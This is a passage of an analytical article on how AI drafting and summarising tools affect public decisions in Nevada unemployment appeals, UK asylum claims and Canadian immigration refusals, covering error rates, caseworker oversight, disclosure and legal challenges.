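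The model's error rate and the share of mistakes that caseworkers catch may also be linked. State Senator Skip Daly, a critic of the project, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If better drafts made caseworkers less watchful, so that they caught 20 per cent of mistakes instead of 50, halving the model's errors from 100 to 50 would only reduce wrong rulings from 50 to 40.

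If the second state worker also caught half of the wrong drafts, independently of the first, 25 would get through instead of 50. But someone who sees a colleague's approval on the file will probably check less carefully, which would keep the figure closer to 50.

These sums assume that caseworkers never spoil a correct draft. If they wrongly changed 1 per cent of the 900 good ones, that would add nine wrong rulings. Even so, 50 wrong rulings per 1,000 may not be worse than before, because caseworkers also make mistakes on their own. If they got 6 per cent of rulings wrong unaided, the tool would be a slight improvement even if they caught only half of its faulty drafts. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only once they have established that the tools are at least as good as a human.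 Establishing that requires an error rate for unaided caseworkers, which DETR has not supplied.

The agency could estimate fairly cheaply what share of mistakes caseworkers catch, because it already has old appeals and the draft rulings for them. It could give caseworkers a batch in which some drafts contain known mistakes and count how many they find. As in Colorado, staff might take more care than usual during a trial, so the result would be an upper limit.

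### Results reported before the launch

In 2025 DETR entered the tool for an award from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. Its entry, *Transforming Public Service*, lists decision times "reduced by up to 75%" and calls the early results transformational. A May 2025 Route Fifty article also describes the system as running, and reports the same gain as a process four times quicker.

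Ten months later, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency would start using the tool "in the coming weeks" and that disappointing accuracy had delayed it. The 2025 figures most likely came from trials, although neither Stanfield nor the award entry described them as trial results.

The award entry is weak evidence of how quickly real decisions are made. It gives no number of cases, baseline or method, and "up to" describes only the best result. At most, it supports the claim that the model could prepare some drafts quickly. The entry also cites "external validation from the Department of Justice" on timeliness, which is odd because the Department of Labor is the federal department that oversees unemployment insurance. The 2026 report is better evidence of where the project stood because it rests on the agency's admission of a delay, but it can't show how the tool has performed since.

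The shrinking backlog doesn't show that the tool works either. In 2025 Stanfield said that the agency was "pretty much caught up", and credited the new system. But Sewell had already told Gizmodo in September 2024, months before the planned launch, that the queue had fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000. DETR was also replacing its whole unemployment system. According to NASCIO's *Modern UI, Stronger Collections*, that project ended in July 2025 and put taxes, benefits and appeals on a single platform. Any later gain in speed could come partly from that change.

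It is unclear whether caseworkers now use the tool on live appeals. Later in 2026, Las Vegas human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll wrote in a Nevada Independent opinion piece, *Wrong answers, faster*, that DETR "has rolled out" the system. He gave no launch date and was unsure whether claimants "will be informed" about it, so the piece is weak evidence of a launch. The agency does not appear to have published results from live cases, such as how often caseworkers override the draft or how many rulings are overturned on further appeal.

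### Consent, notice and hurried review

Nevada does not require claimants' consent before their appeals go through the model, and Driscoll says they cannot opt out. State Senator Dina Neal objects that Nevada is "contracting a Nevada citizen's rights without their consent, without their knowledge." Her 2025 bill to increase state oversight of AI failed, and she plans to bring another in 2027.

DETR has responded mainly on data security, which does not address Neal's objection that nobody asks the claimant. The data stay in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that, under the contract, Google has no access to information that identifies people in the hearings and may not use the confidential data for other purposes. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents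 and considered the platform itself secure.

Meaningful consent would be hard to get, though. A claimant behind on rent has little choice if refusing the tool means a longer wait, and claimants have never had a say in how caseworkers write their rulings. The case for notice is stronger because telling people takes almost no effort, and a claimant who knows a model wrote the first draft has a reason to check that the ruling addresses every document and cites the right law.

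The other main objection is that reviews will be rushed. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, argued in Gizmodo that the agency can save the time it wants only if the review is very cursory. The agency's figures support this for rulings that used to take ten minutes, but for three-hour rulings they support it only if a proper review means rereading the whole transcript. Michele Evermore, a former Labor Department official, worried about staff who only have to tick a box while managers press them to clear a backlog. Driscoll thinks that a caseworker who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck, particularly when the agency's director has publicly championed the system.

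The agency responds that a person reviews everything. "It's a tool," Sewell told The Nevada Independent, and according to the award entry, caseworkers keep full authority over the decision. Stanfield also told Gizmodo that a committee would monitor the model for bias and invented facts, weekly during development and every three months after the launch. These safeguards are reasonable, but caseworkers may still lack the time to use their authority, and a recurring mistake could affect three months of rulings before the committee met.

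The rule about disagreements may even discourage overrides. The agency investigates when a caseworker revises a draft, but nothing happens when one signs a wrong draft unless the claimant complains. This gives busy caseworkers a reason to sign drafts unchanged. DETR could reduce that incentive by also investigating a random sample of unchanged drafts, which would catch some of the missed errors.

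Driscoll also sees a constitutional problem. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case on government benefits, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and the government's interest in efficiency. Claimants in Nevada still get a hearing in front of a person, so a challenge would probably have to show that the reviewed drafts lead to more wrong rulings than caseworkers made alone. The published figures are not enough to tell whether they do.

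### Findings of fact in court

Sewell also wanted accurate drafts because the rulings "could end up in a court of law". Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the caseworker's judgement with its own on questions of fact. If a caseworker signs a ruling that contains an invented fact, the court may be unable to overturn it.

In a hypothetical case, a cook loses her job after missing two shifts. She testifies at the hearing that she had told her manager she was ill, and the manager denies it. If the draft ruling applies the wrong statute, a court can correct that error of law. But if the draft finds that she gave no warning, that is a finding of fact, and the court won't hear the two witnesses again to decide which was telling the truth.

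American courts generally ask whether there was enough evidence to support an agency's finding, so a finding with no basis in the record should be easier to challenge than the one against the cook, which had the manager's denial to support it. The caseworker might have believed her if left to write the ruling alone, but read a confidently worded draft in the manager's favor and let it stand. A court could not tell from the ruling that this had happened.

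According to the award entry, the tool leaves caseworkers more time for tasks such as judging witnesses' credibility. But a draft that recommends an outcome in the cook's case already accepts one witness's account over the other's, and the model produced it from a transcript, without seeing either witness. As a simple precaution, caseworkers could write down their main findings straight after the hearing, before they open the draft. This would take a few minutes and give them something of their own to compare it with.

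Matthew Dahl, who co-wrote the Yale and Stanford study, warned that when a person edits a ruling drafted by a model, officials and courts may struggle to trace the source of an error. DETR could avoid part of this problem by keeping the caseworker's notes and the unedited draft with the signed ruling. The cook's lawyer could then see whether the finding against her started with the caseworker or the model, though not why the model made it.

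## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Nevada's caseworkers sign rulings on hearings they conducted themselves, but the official who decides an asylum claim in the United Kingdom may never have met the applicant and may have only the transcript of a colleague's interview. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026 the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, has used a language model to summarize them for its caseworkers, officially called decision-makers. The caseworker still writes the decision, so the model influences it through what the caseworker reads beforehand.

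### One tool for the person, one for the country

Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, a caseworker decides an asylum claim in two stages. The caseworker first considers whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then considers whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would face persecution after returning, without protection from the state.

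The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the interview transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country by finding and summarising passages from the Home Office's country notes. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is much weaker than current ones. Both tools write new text instead of taking the caseworker to the original words, as an index or ordinary search would.

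Suppose an applicant named Samuel says early in his asylum interview that a cousin threatened to kill him for having a relationship with a man. On page 34 of the transcript, he mentions that the cousin commands the local police. The AI summary correctly records that a relative threatened him, but omits the reason for the threat and the cousin's position. The caseworker therefore asks the policy search tool whether the police protect people from violent relatives, learns that they sometimes do, and refuses the claim on the grounds that Samuel could have gone to the police.

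### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office piloted both tools in 2024. In each pilot, one group of caseworkers used the tool and a comparison group worked without it. The results are in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
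| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision.

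These figures are rough. The Home Office chose offices by availability, caseworkers logged their own cases, and the published note gives no margins of error. In the summary pilot, each caseworker logged only about three cases in eight weeks, so some caseworkers may have left cases out.

Reviewers also assessed a sample of decisions from each group using the department's usual quality checks. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and linked none of the failures to the summaries. But the note doesn't give the sample size, which could easily have been too small to reveal a modest difference. It also doesn't state whether the reviewers read the transcripts, and they would not have noticed Samuel's police commander without them.

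### The faulty summaries that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists checked every summary in the pilot before caseworkers received it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. This protected the applicants, but the pilot could not test whether caseworkers catch faulty summaries, because the specialists had already removed the ones they recognised. The quality scores and time savings also come from summaries that had passed this check, and the note doesn't mention subtracting the specialists' time from the 23 minutes saved.

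Six of the 26 caseworkers who replied to the survey were not fully confident in the summaries, which is the 23 per cent that critics often cite. Even if those 26 were typical, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 42 per cent. The second phase of the pilot produced only six replies, which the Home Office left out. The 5 per cent who lacked confidence in the policy search tool were two people out of 39. Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, because caseworkers who fully trust a faulty summary are the most likely to pass on its mistakes.

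The evidence on over-reliance is more limited. The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt that it had influenced their decisions. But people may not notice their own automation bias, and few officials would tell their employer that they had relied too heavily on a summary.

Some users complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. By contrast, users of the policy search tool reported sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of their queries.

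### Checks since the rollout

All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search tool since July 2025. The summary tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament from the minister responsible at the time (Norris, 2026).

Specialists no longer check every summary. The Electronic Immigration Network, an information service on immigration law, reported in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 of them (22 per cent) failed the first review. A second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, or 15 per cent of the whole sample. The Open Rights Group points out that both rates are well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

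The rates are not directly comparable, because the Home Office now applies a different standard. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post that draws on replies to information requests, describes the marking form. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, including whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a poor relevance score can't make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Samuel's summary might therefore have failed in 2024 and passed in 2026, so the live failure rate may understate the problem.

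The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries, assuming that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in those months. That total looks too high, since only 62,171 cases were waiting for an initial decision at the end of September 2025. But even if the tool produced just 10,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked only 2 per cent of them, and at a failure rate of 15 per cent, about 1,500 faulty summaries would have been in circulation.

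Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Some caseworkers presumably noticed a mistake, went back to the transcript and told nobody, but seven is still very few, and there is no better published evidence on whether caseworkers catch errors in live use. The tool does not learn from its users, according to a Home Office statement quoted in Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), so a mistake that nobody reports is likely to recur.

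The policy search tool is checked less. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask it, but Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had stopped.

Overall, asylum decisions have not sped up as promised either. Since April 2026 the Home Office has made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 per cent. Staffing or policy changes could explain both, so these figures are not evidence that the tools slow decisions down.

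### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

Ministers respond to most criticism by saying that the tools only assist. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. If the caseworker handling Samuel's claim follows this rule, they will read page 34 of his transcript before refusing him. In October, a Home Office spokesperson likewise said that the tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

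Illingworth sees a contradiction here, because caseworkers in the pilot saved their 23 minutes on reviewing transcripts. In his view, the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated. Months can pass between an interview and a decision, and a caseworker who has already read the transcript can reasonably use a summary as a reminder, as some in the pilot did. A long document is also quicker to read when you know roughly what is in it.

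A caseworker who opens an unfamiliar file has less excuse for skimming the transcript. At 300 words a page, a 50-page transcript takes an hour to read at an ordinary pace, so anyone who spent only the pilot's average of 49 minutes on it would be skimming. The Home Office's regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document. According to Illingworth, they leave out the summary itself, so they would not reveal that a refusal had copied a mistake from it.

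### Unequal effort to accept and to reject

How much people check also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. A separate Home Office tool for immigration enforcement, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends cases for officials to act on. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International reportedly show that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, because officials have to explain rejections.

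Officials' explanations for rejecting recommendations show the department where the tool goes wrong. But requiring explanations only for rejections gives officials an incentive to accept the tool's recommendations, just as Nevada's practice of investigating only revised drafts does. The department could ask for a sentence of reasons for every decision, although officials who accept most recommendations would soon paste in the same sentence each time. It might do better to ask for reasons for a random tenth of acceptances, which would take little time and be harder to answer by rote.

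The asylum summary tool does not recommend accepting or rejecting a claim, but relying on a summary takes far less work than questioning it. Samuel's caseworker can read the summary in a few minutes, while checking it means searching 50 pages without page references. Adding references would make wrong facts easier to check, but they would not reveal omissions, just as they would not reveal the documents missing from Nevada's drafts. An index of the transcript that listed every mention of the police would have led the caseworker to page 34.

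### The legal opinion of March 2026

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, suggest an index as one alternative in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group. The opinion relies on public information and does not bind any court. The barristers do not argue that AI summaries are unlawful in themselves. They make little of the rules against delegating a decision and fettering a discretion, and rely on other grounds, because as far as they can tell caseworkers still use their own judgement.

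The Home Office's duty of inquiry applied before it introduced the tools. Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that it had to find out how often each tool is wrong, whether decisions get worse, whether some groups fare worse than others, and whether another method would save as much time. They think it must also keep monitoring all of this after the rollout. Courts usually let an authority decide, within reason, how much investigation is enough, but the barristers expect them to be stricter about asylum, where a mistake can send someone back to be tortured.

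The Home Office can point to its pilots. According to Norris, a Cabinet Office evaluation team reviewed and agreed their methods. The barristers consider the quality check inadequate because they read it as only comparing the two groups' outcomes. But the published note suggests that reviewers judged whether each decision was sound, which is a better test. The Home Office has a weaker case on the policy search tool, because the pilot measured the tool's accuracy only by asking users and the later testing has stopped.

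The search for alternatives matters because the time saved is worth little. Saving 23 minutes per case over 1,000 cases frees about 383 hours. If staff cost £30 an hour, an invented but plausible figure, that time is worth £11,500. The barristers cite a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs around £4,000, so three extra appeals per 1,000 cases would cancel out the saving.

A second ground is that the caseworker must consider all the relevant evidence. The barristers argue that a caseworker who never properly considered a fact has not met this duty, even if the tool processed it. If Samuel's caseworker relied on the summary, nobody weighed the cousin's job. The barristers accept that "no issue would arise" if the caseworker had considered all the original material, so the ground depends on what the caseworker read.

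That is hard to prove, because a caseworker whose refusal letter doesn't mention the cousin's job could have missed it or could have read it and thought it unimportant. But courts expect the reasons for an asylum refusal to show that the caseworker considered everything in the applicant's favour, so the omission would count against the Home Office. The barristers also want the system to record each step the caseworker takes. A log showing that someone opened the transcript for two minutes would be strong evidence for Samuel, and one showing an hour and a half would help the Home Office.

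If the summary is wrong rather than incomplete, the decision may rest on a material error of fact. Suppose it called the cousin a former police officer and the refusal relied on this. Samuel's lawyer can compare the refusal with the transcript, which the Home Office makes available to applicants or their representatives. This may be the easiest ground for a challenge, because the lawyer doesn't have to show that a model made the mistake, or even know that the Home Office used one.

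The barristers' firmest conclusion is that fairness gives applicants a right to know that AI is involved in their claim and how, and to see what it produced. They consider the current failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful". Their argument is strongest for the interview summary, because applicants know best what they said and could quickly correct mistakes.

The Home Office has refused to tell applicants about the summaries. It explained in reply to an information request that the summary is an additional aid and that the caseworker still has to review the full transcript. This reasoning has some merit, because caseworkers have always made private notes, which can also leave things out, and nobody expects the department to send those to applicants. But caseworkers have to read the transcript to make notes on it, whereas they can receive a summary without reading the transcript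 at all. It would also take the department very little work to attach the summary to the transcript it already provides. No court has yet decided whether applicants have a right to this information, and the rights for people subject to solely automated decisions are of little use to them while a caseworker writes the decision.

Data protection law offers another way to obtain the summary, which contains personal data, often about religion, politics or sexuality. The UK General Data Protection Regulation requires this data to be accurate, and people can normally ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. The law makes an exemption where this would harm immigration control, but the barristers can't see how it would apply. Samuel could request his summary today, but he would have to know that it exists.

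The equality ground is harder to assess. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and religions, among other groups. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but had too few cases to test every group. According to Norris, the department completed equality assessments before the pilots and planned to publish an updated one after the rollout. It was fair for the barristers not to be satisfied that the department had met this duty without seeing an assessment, but the lack of a published one doesn't show that none was carried out.

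They also argue that a practice allowing caseworkers to overlook important facts would probably fall short of the European Convention on Human Rights without adequate safeguards, including a robust appeals process. The Convention forbids sending anyone to face torture, which requires a rigorous examination of the risk.

The government's AI Playbook, a 2025 guide for departments, calls for openness and meaningful human control. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles for these tools. In their opinion, the barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole creates a direct legal duty, but they think courts would use it to help decide what is reasonable and fair. On most other grounds, they describe a significant risk of unlawfulness rather than an established breach. Campaigners have sometimes overstated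 the opinion. The Open Rights Group, for example, describes it as finding that the failure to follow the Playbook is likely to be unlawful.

### Appeals and inspections

The Open Rights Group said in March that the opinion opened the way to legal challenges by applicants, but no court is known to have ruled on either tool. One reason may be that refused applicants can normally appeal to a tribunal, where a judge considers the claim afresh. Samuel could tell the judge about his cousin, and his lawyer would have little reason to spend time on why the caseworker had missed it. The appeal is a real safeguard, but it comes after a wrongful refusal and perhaps a long wait. Judges may be reading AI summaries too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that can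 summarise cases.

The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note that said they could safely go home. Nobody could find the note, and in a 2026 appeal a senior judge found that it had probably never existed, according to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026). *СМИ* (RIA Novosti, 2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Guardian article, attributes the note to AI, but it is unclear whether either of the asylum tools was involved. If the note never existed, the caseworker who relied on it can't have read it, even though the Home Office designed its policy search tool so that caseworkers would have to open the full country note.

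An inspection may come before a court ruling. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "varied". In 2026, while planning the following year's inspections, the inspector asked the Open Rights Group for more information, but had not confirmed by late October whether those inspections would include the tools. An inspection could compare a sample of summaries with their transcripts and the decisions that followed. Applicants and their lawyers cannot make that comparison while the Home Office withholds the summaries.

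## Canadian immigration refusals and the officer's responsibility

Canada's immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada) is somewhat more open than the British Home Office about the software its officers use. Notes on refused applications sometimes record that the officer used a processing tool named Chinook, and in February 2026 a refusal letter disclosed the use of generative AI. Canada's Federal Court has ruled on Chinook several times, while no British court is known to have ruled on the Home Office's asylum tools.

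### What Chinook displays and who decides

Chinook runs in Microsoft Excel. The department developed it in 2018 because it was receiving more and more applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) described how it works. One module arranges information from the department's main case system in columns, such as age and marital status, so that a caseworker can get through many applications quickly. The caseworker can open the applicant's documents at the same time. Another module offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the caseworker can adapt to the case.

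Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The evidence in *Mehrara* supports this. But a tool can still affect a decision that a person makes. Chinook's columns determine what the caseworker sees first, and a caseworker who picks a ready-made sentence can refuse an application without writing anything about the applicant.

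The department also uses statistical models to sort visitor visa applications before a caseworker opens them. It began with applications from China and India in 2018 and has included all countries since January 2022. The models automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications and send the rest to caseworkers. The models can't refuse anyone, and the department trains caseworkers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

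Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, the applicants' lawyer in *Mehrara*, points to internal figures suggesting that caseworkers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. At 250 words a minute, a caseworker could read about one page in that time, and a study plan alone can be longer. But the figure can't show how long anyone spent on a particular refusal, and it may be an average that includes many easy approvals. In court, the department disputed the applicants' own estimate of the time available.

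### How the Federal Court reviews these refusals

On judicial review, the Federal Court asks whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Vavilov*, a reasonable decision needs intelligible reasons that fit the law and the evidence.

*Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464) is still the leading case on Chinook, according to *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026). A visa officer in Ankara had refused a work permit, doubting that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that AI had produced the decision. Justice Brown found that the officer had made it, so any use of AI was irrelevant. The outcome depended on whether the decision was reasonable, and "to hold otherwise would elevate process over substance." This is close to the Copenhagen argument for judging all reasons by one standard, whoever or whatever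 drafted them.

Prehar points out in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked, and the government had not rebutted the applicant's description of it. Brown therefore accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the department says that Chinook contains no AI. The ruling's principle doesn't depend on whether AI was used, but the court called the tool irrelevant without knowing what it had shown the caseworker.

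Calling the software "irrelevant" also goes too far, because it may cause an unreasonable decision by hiding a document from the officer. Later rulings allow for this. In *Raja* (2023 FC 719), the court accepted that an applicant could try to show that Chinook had made the procedure unfair in his case, but this applicant had no evidence. In *Khosravi* (2023 FC 805), a woman had explained her study plan in some detail and the officer had responded with a stock sentence. Justice Grammond concluded that the officer had not properly considered the plan. He didn't know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

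In *Safarian* (2023 FC 775), Justice Grammond accepted that officers may lawfully use stock sentences as long as the court can tell that they considered the facts. He set the refusal aside because the officer's reasons made no sense given the evidence.

*Mehrara* (2024 FC 1554) tested the approach most thoroughly. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a chemical engineering degree, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She applied to study management in Canada and explained how the course would help her run a new workshop. The officer saw no "logical progression" in her plan. The officer also thought her ties to Iran would be weaker because her son was coming with her, although her husband was staying behind. Justice Battista found both points unreasonable because the officer had not explained them despite detailed evidence to the contrary, and sent the case to a different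 officer.

Her lawyers also asked the court to drop, whenever a caseworker had used Chinook, the legal presumption in Canada that officials have considered all the evidence in front of them. Under this presumption, a sign-off in effect counts as proof of review unless the applicant shows otherwise. Battista kept it, because without it officials would have to discuss every document in every decision. He thought applicants could still rebut it fairly easily if the evidence was important, usually by showing that the reasons didn't mention that evidence.

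Battista rejected the lawyers' request for Chinook's spreadsheets and the caseworker's working notes. Mehrara had won by comparing her evidence with the reasons for the refusal, so the court needed nothing else. The request would have failed anyway, because the department deletes this material every day. But Battista warned that the deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially in cases with risk indicators, which are warnings drawn from patterns in earlier applications. Mehrara's file had none, and the caseworker testified that she didn't know what they were.

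The court has since ruled similarly. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a later case in which the court found nothing suspicious in near-identical refusals for members of one family, because the applicants had all relied on the same documents. Yazdani's *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (2026) reports that the court rejected a claim of "mass refusal" of work permits in *Kamyab* (2026 FC 97). Published rulings may give too favourable a picture of Chinook refusals, though. Prehar reports that many early challenges ended in settlements, and the government presumably settled those it expected to lose.

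Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the cases as requiring applicants to connect the tool to a specific error. That is a fair summary, but applicants rarely have the evidence to do this. In practice, they do better by challenging the reasons for refusal without mentioning the tool.

### The health scientist's refusal

Kémy Adé, a French researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, works at McMaster University in Ontario. In late February 2026 the department refused her application for permanent residence because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The refusal letter listed her duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. The Toronto Star first reported the case, and Peoples Gazette's *Canada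 rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) retells it at length, though its headline wrongly calls her Nigerian.

A disclaimer at the bottom of the letter disclosed the use of generative AI, apparently for the first time in a Canadian immigration refusal. In the disclaimer, the department also stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision, according to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, haroldbasset's Slashdot summary of the Star's report.

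Adé had never done this work or described it in her application. Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, infers that the AI "hallucinated" the job description. He may be right, since language models do invent details, but no one outside the department appears to have seen the generated text. A model summarising an immunologist's employment letter would be more likely to invent laboratory work than robot panels. Duties this specific and this far from her field could also have come from another applicant's file, which the software or a person might have mixed up with hers.

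How much the disclaimer meant depends on how the error occurred. If the model supplied the duties, the caseworker either didn't compare them with her application or did so very carelessly. But the caseworker might have checked an accurate summary and then pasted the wrong paragraph into the letter. The disclaimer would then have been true but no help to Adé, because it covered only the generated text, not the whole letter.

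The department says that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no role in it. This may be true in the narrow sense that no model recommended a refusal. But the department refused Adé because of what it thought her job was, and if a model supplied that information, the refusal was based on the model's output. Vukelic could not understand how any human being could have made the decision, and said that he "would love to see what the officer saw".

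The letter's sentence about verification is weak evidence of a review. It looks like standard text that would appear however long the check took, and the published accounts don't describe what the officer compared or corrected. A better record would cite the page of the application that supports each duty. A caseworker who had to cite a page for the robot panels would have found that Adé's application didn't mention them.

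Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The result does not appear to be public. If the department had declined, Adé could have gone to the Federal Court, as Powell (2026) points out in *When AI gets it wrong*, and she would have had a strong case. She was also fortunate that the error was so obvious. If a summary had left out six months of relevant work, the letter might have cited only a lack of experience, and she could have spent weeks working out why.

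### What the department had said about generative AI

In a November 2024 statement to Parliament, available on openparliament.ca, the department said it did not use "any external generative AI tools", such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on client applications. It said employees could use ChatGPT and Copilot for tasks like drafting emails, and that it had drafted internal guidance on generative AI in application processing.

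The department published its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in February 2026, around the time it refused Adé. The strategy describes "creating summaries" as an everyday administrative task that is low-risk and outside the decision-making process. It confirms that the department now has internal guidelines for generative AI in application processing. The department also promises to validate all AI-generated information rigorously against reliable sources and accepts responsibility for everything its AI does.

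The two documents don't strictly contradict each other. The 2024 statement covered only external tools, and in early 2026 the department launched its own chatbot, IRCC Assistant, which can summarise and analyse text. None of the reports on Adé's case identifies the tool involved. The strategy also separates processing an application from deciding it. A caseworker can therefore rely on a generated summary while the department maintains that generative AI had no part in the decision.

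The minister's briefing note of 12 February 2026 relies heavily on this separation. According to the note, the department does not allow generative AI tools in support of decisions on applications; the word "external" no longer appears. Yet the next paragraph lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses of AI. Later in 2026, the department told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application.

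Separating the two makes sense for a summary of an email about processing times, but not for a summary of Adé's job, because the caseworker had to decide whether that job qualified.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Federal rules also treat such summaries as more than administration. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, binds most federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that assist a caseworker as well as those that replace one, even when a person makes the final decision. One of the guide's examples is a system that summarises client information so that officers can determine eligibility.

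The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients, so labelling a chatbot a beta version doesn't exempt it. It doesn't cover clerical checks, simple calculations, or systems that predate April 2020 and haven't been significantly modified since. The last exclusion may apply to Chinook.

Before a department puts a system into use, it has to complete an assessment with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The result places the system at one of four levels. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches these rules to them:

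| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Must a human make the final decision? | Notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | No | None |
| II | Moderate and probably short-term | No | Plain-language notice |
| III | High and hard to reverse | Yes | Notice and a published description of the system |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | Yes | Notice and a published description of the system |

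The duty to explain also grows with the level. At the lowest level, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must give anyone it refuses a meaningful explanation in plain language. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and senior managers' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

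The 2023 text requires a human decision at levels III and IV but sets no standard for how closely that person must examine the case. It also requires staff training and specific points at which people can intervene, but a hasty sign-off would still meet the requirement for a human decision.

New Canadian Media reports that the department rated its visitor visa models' effects on applicants as moderate and reversible at most. That corresponds to level II, where the directive allows decisions without a human, so the department's rule that only people refuse applications is stricter than required. The rating is open to question, however. University of Toronto researchers compared the department's assessment with thousands of Reddit posts, in which applicants described how delays had disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. Many were using other people's cases to try to work out how the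 department had handled their own.

It is unclear whether the department carried out an assessment for the tool it used on Adé's application. If it treated the summary as an administrative task, it may not have thought it needed one.

### What a court can detect in short or standard reasons

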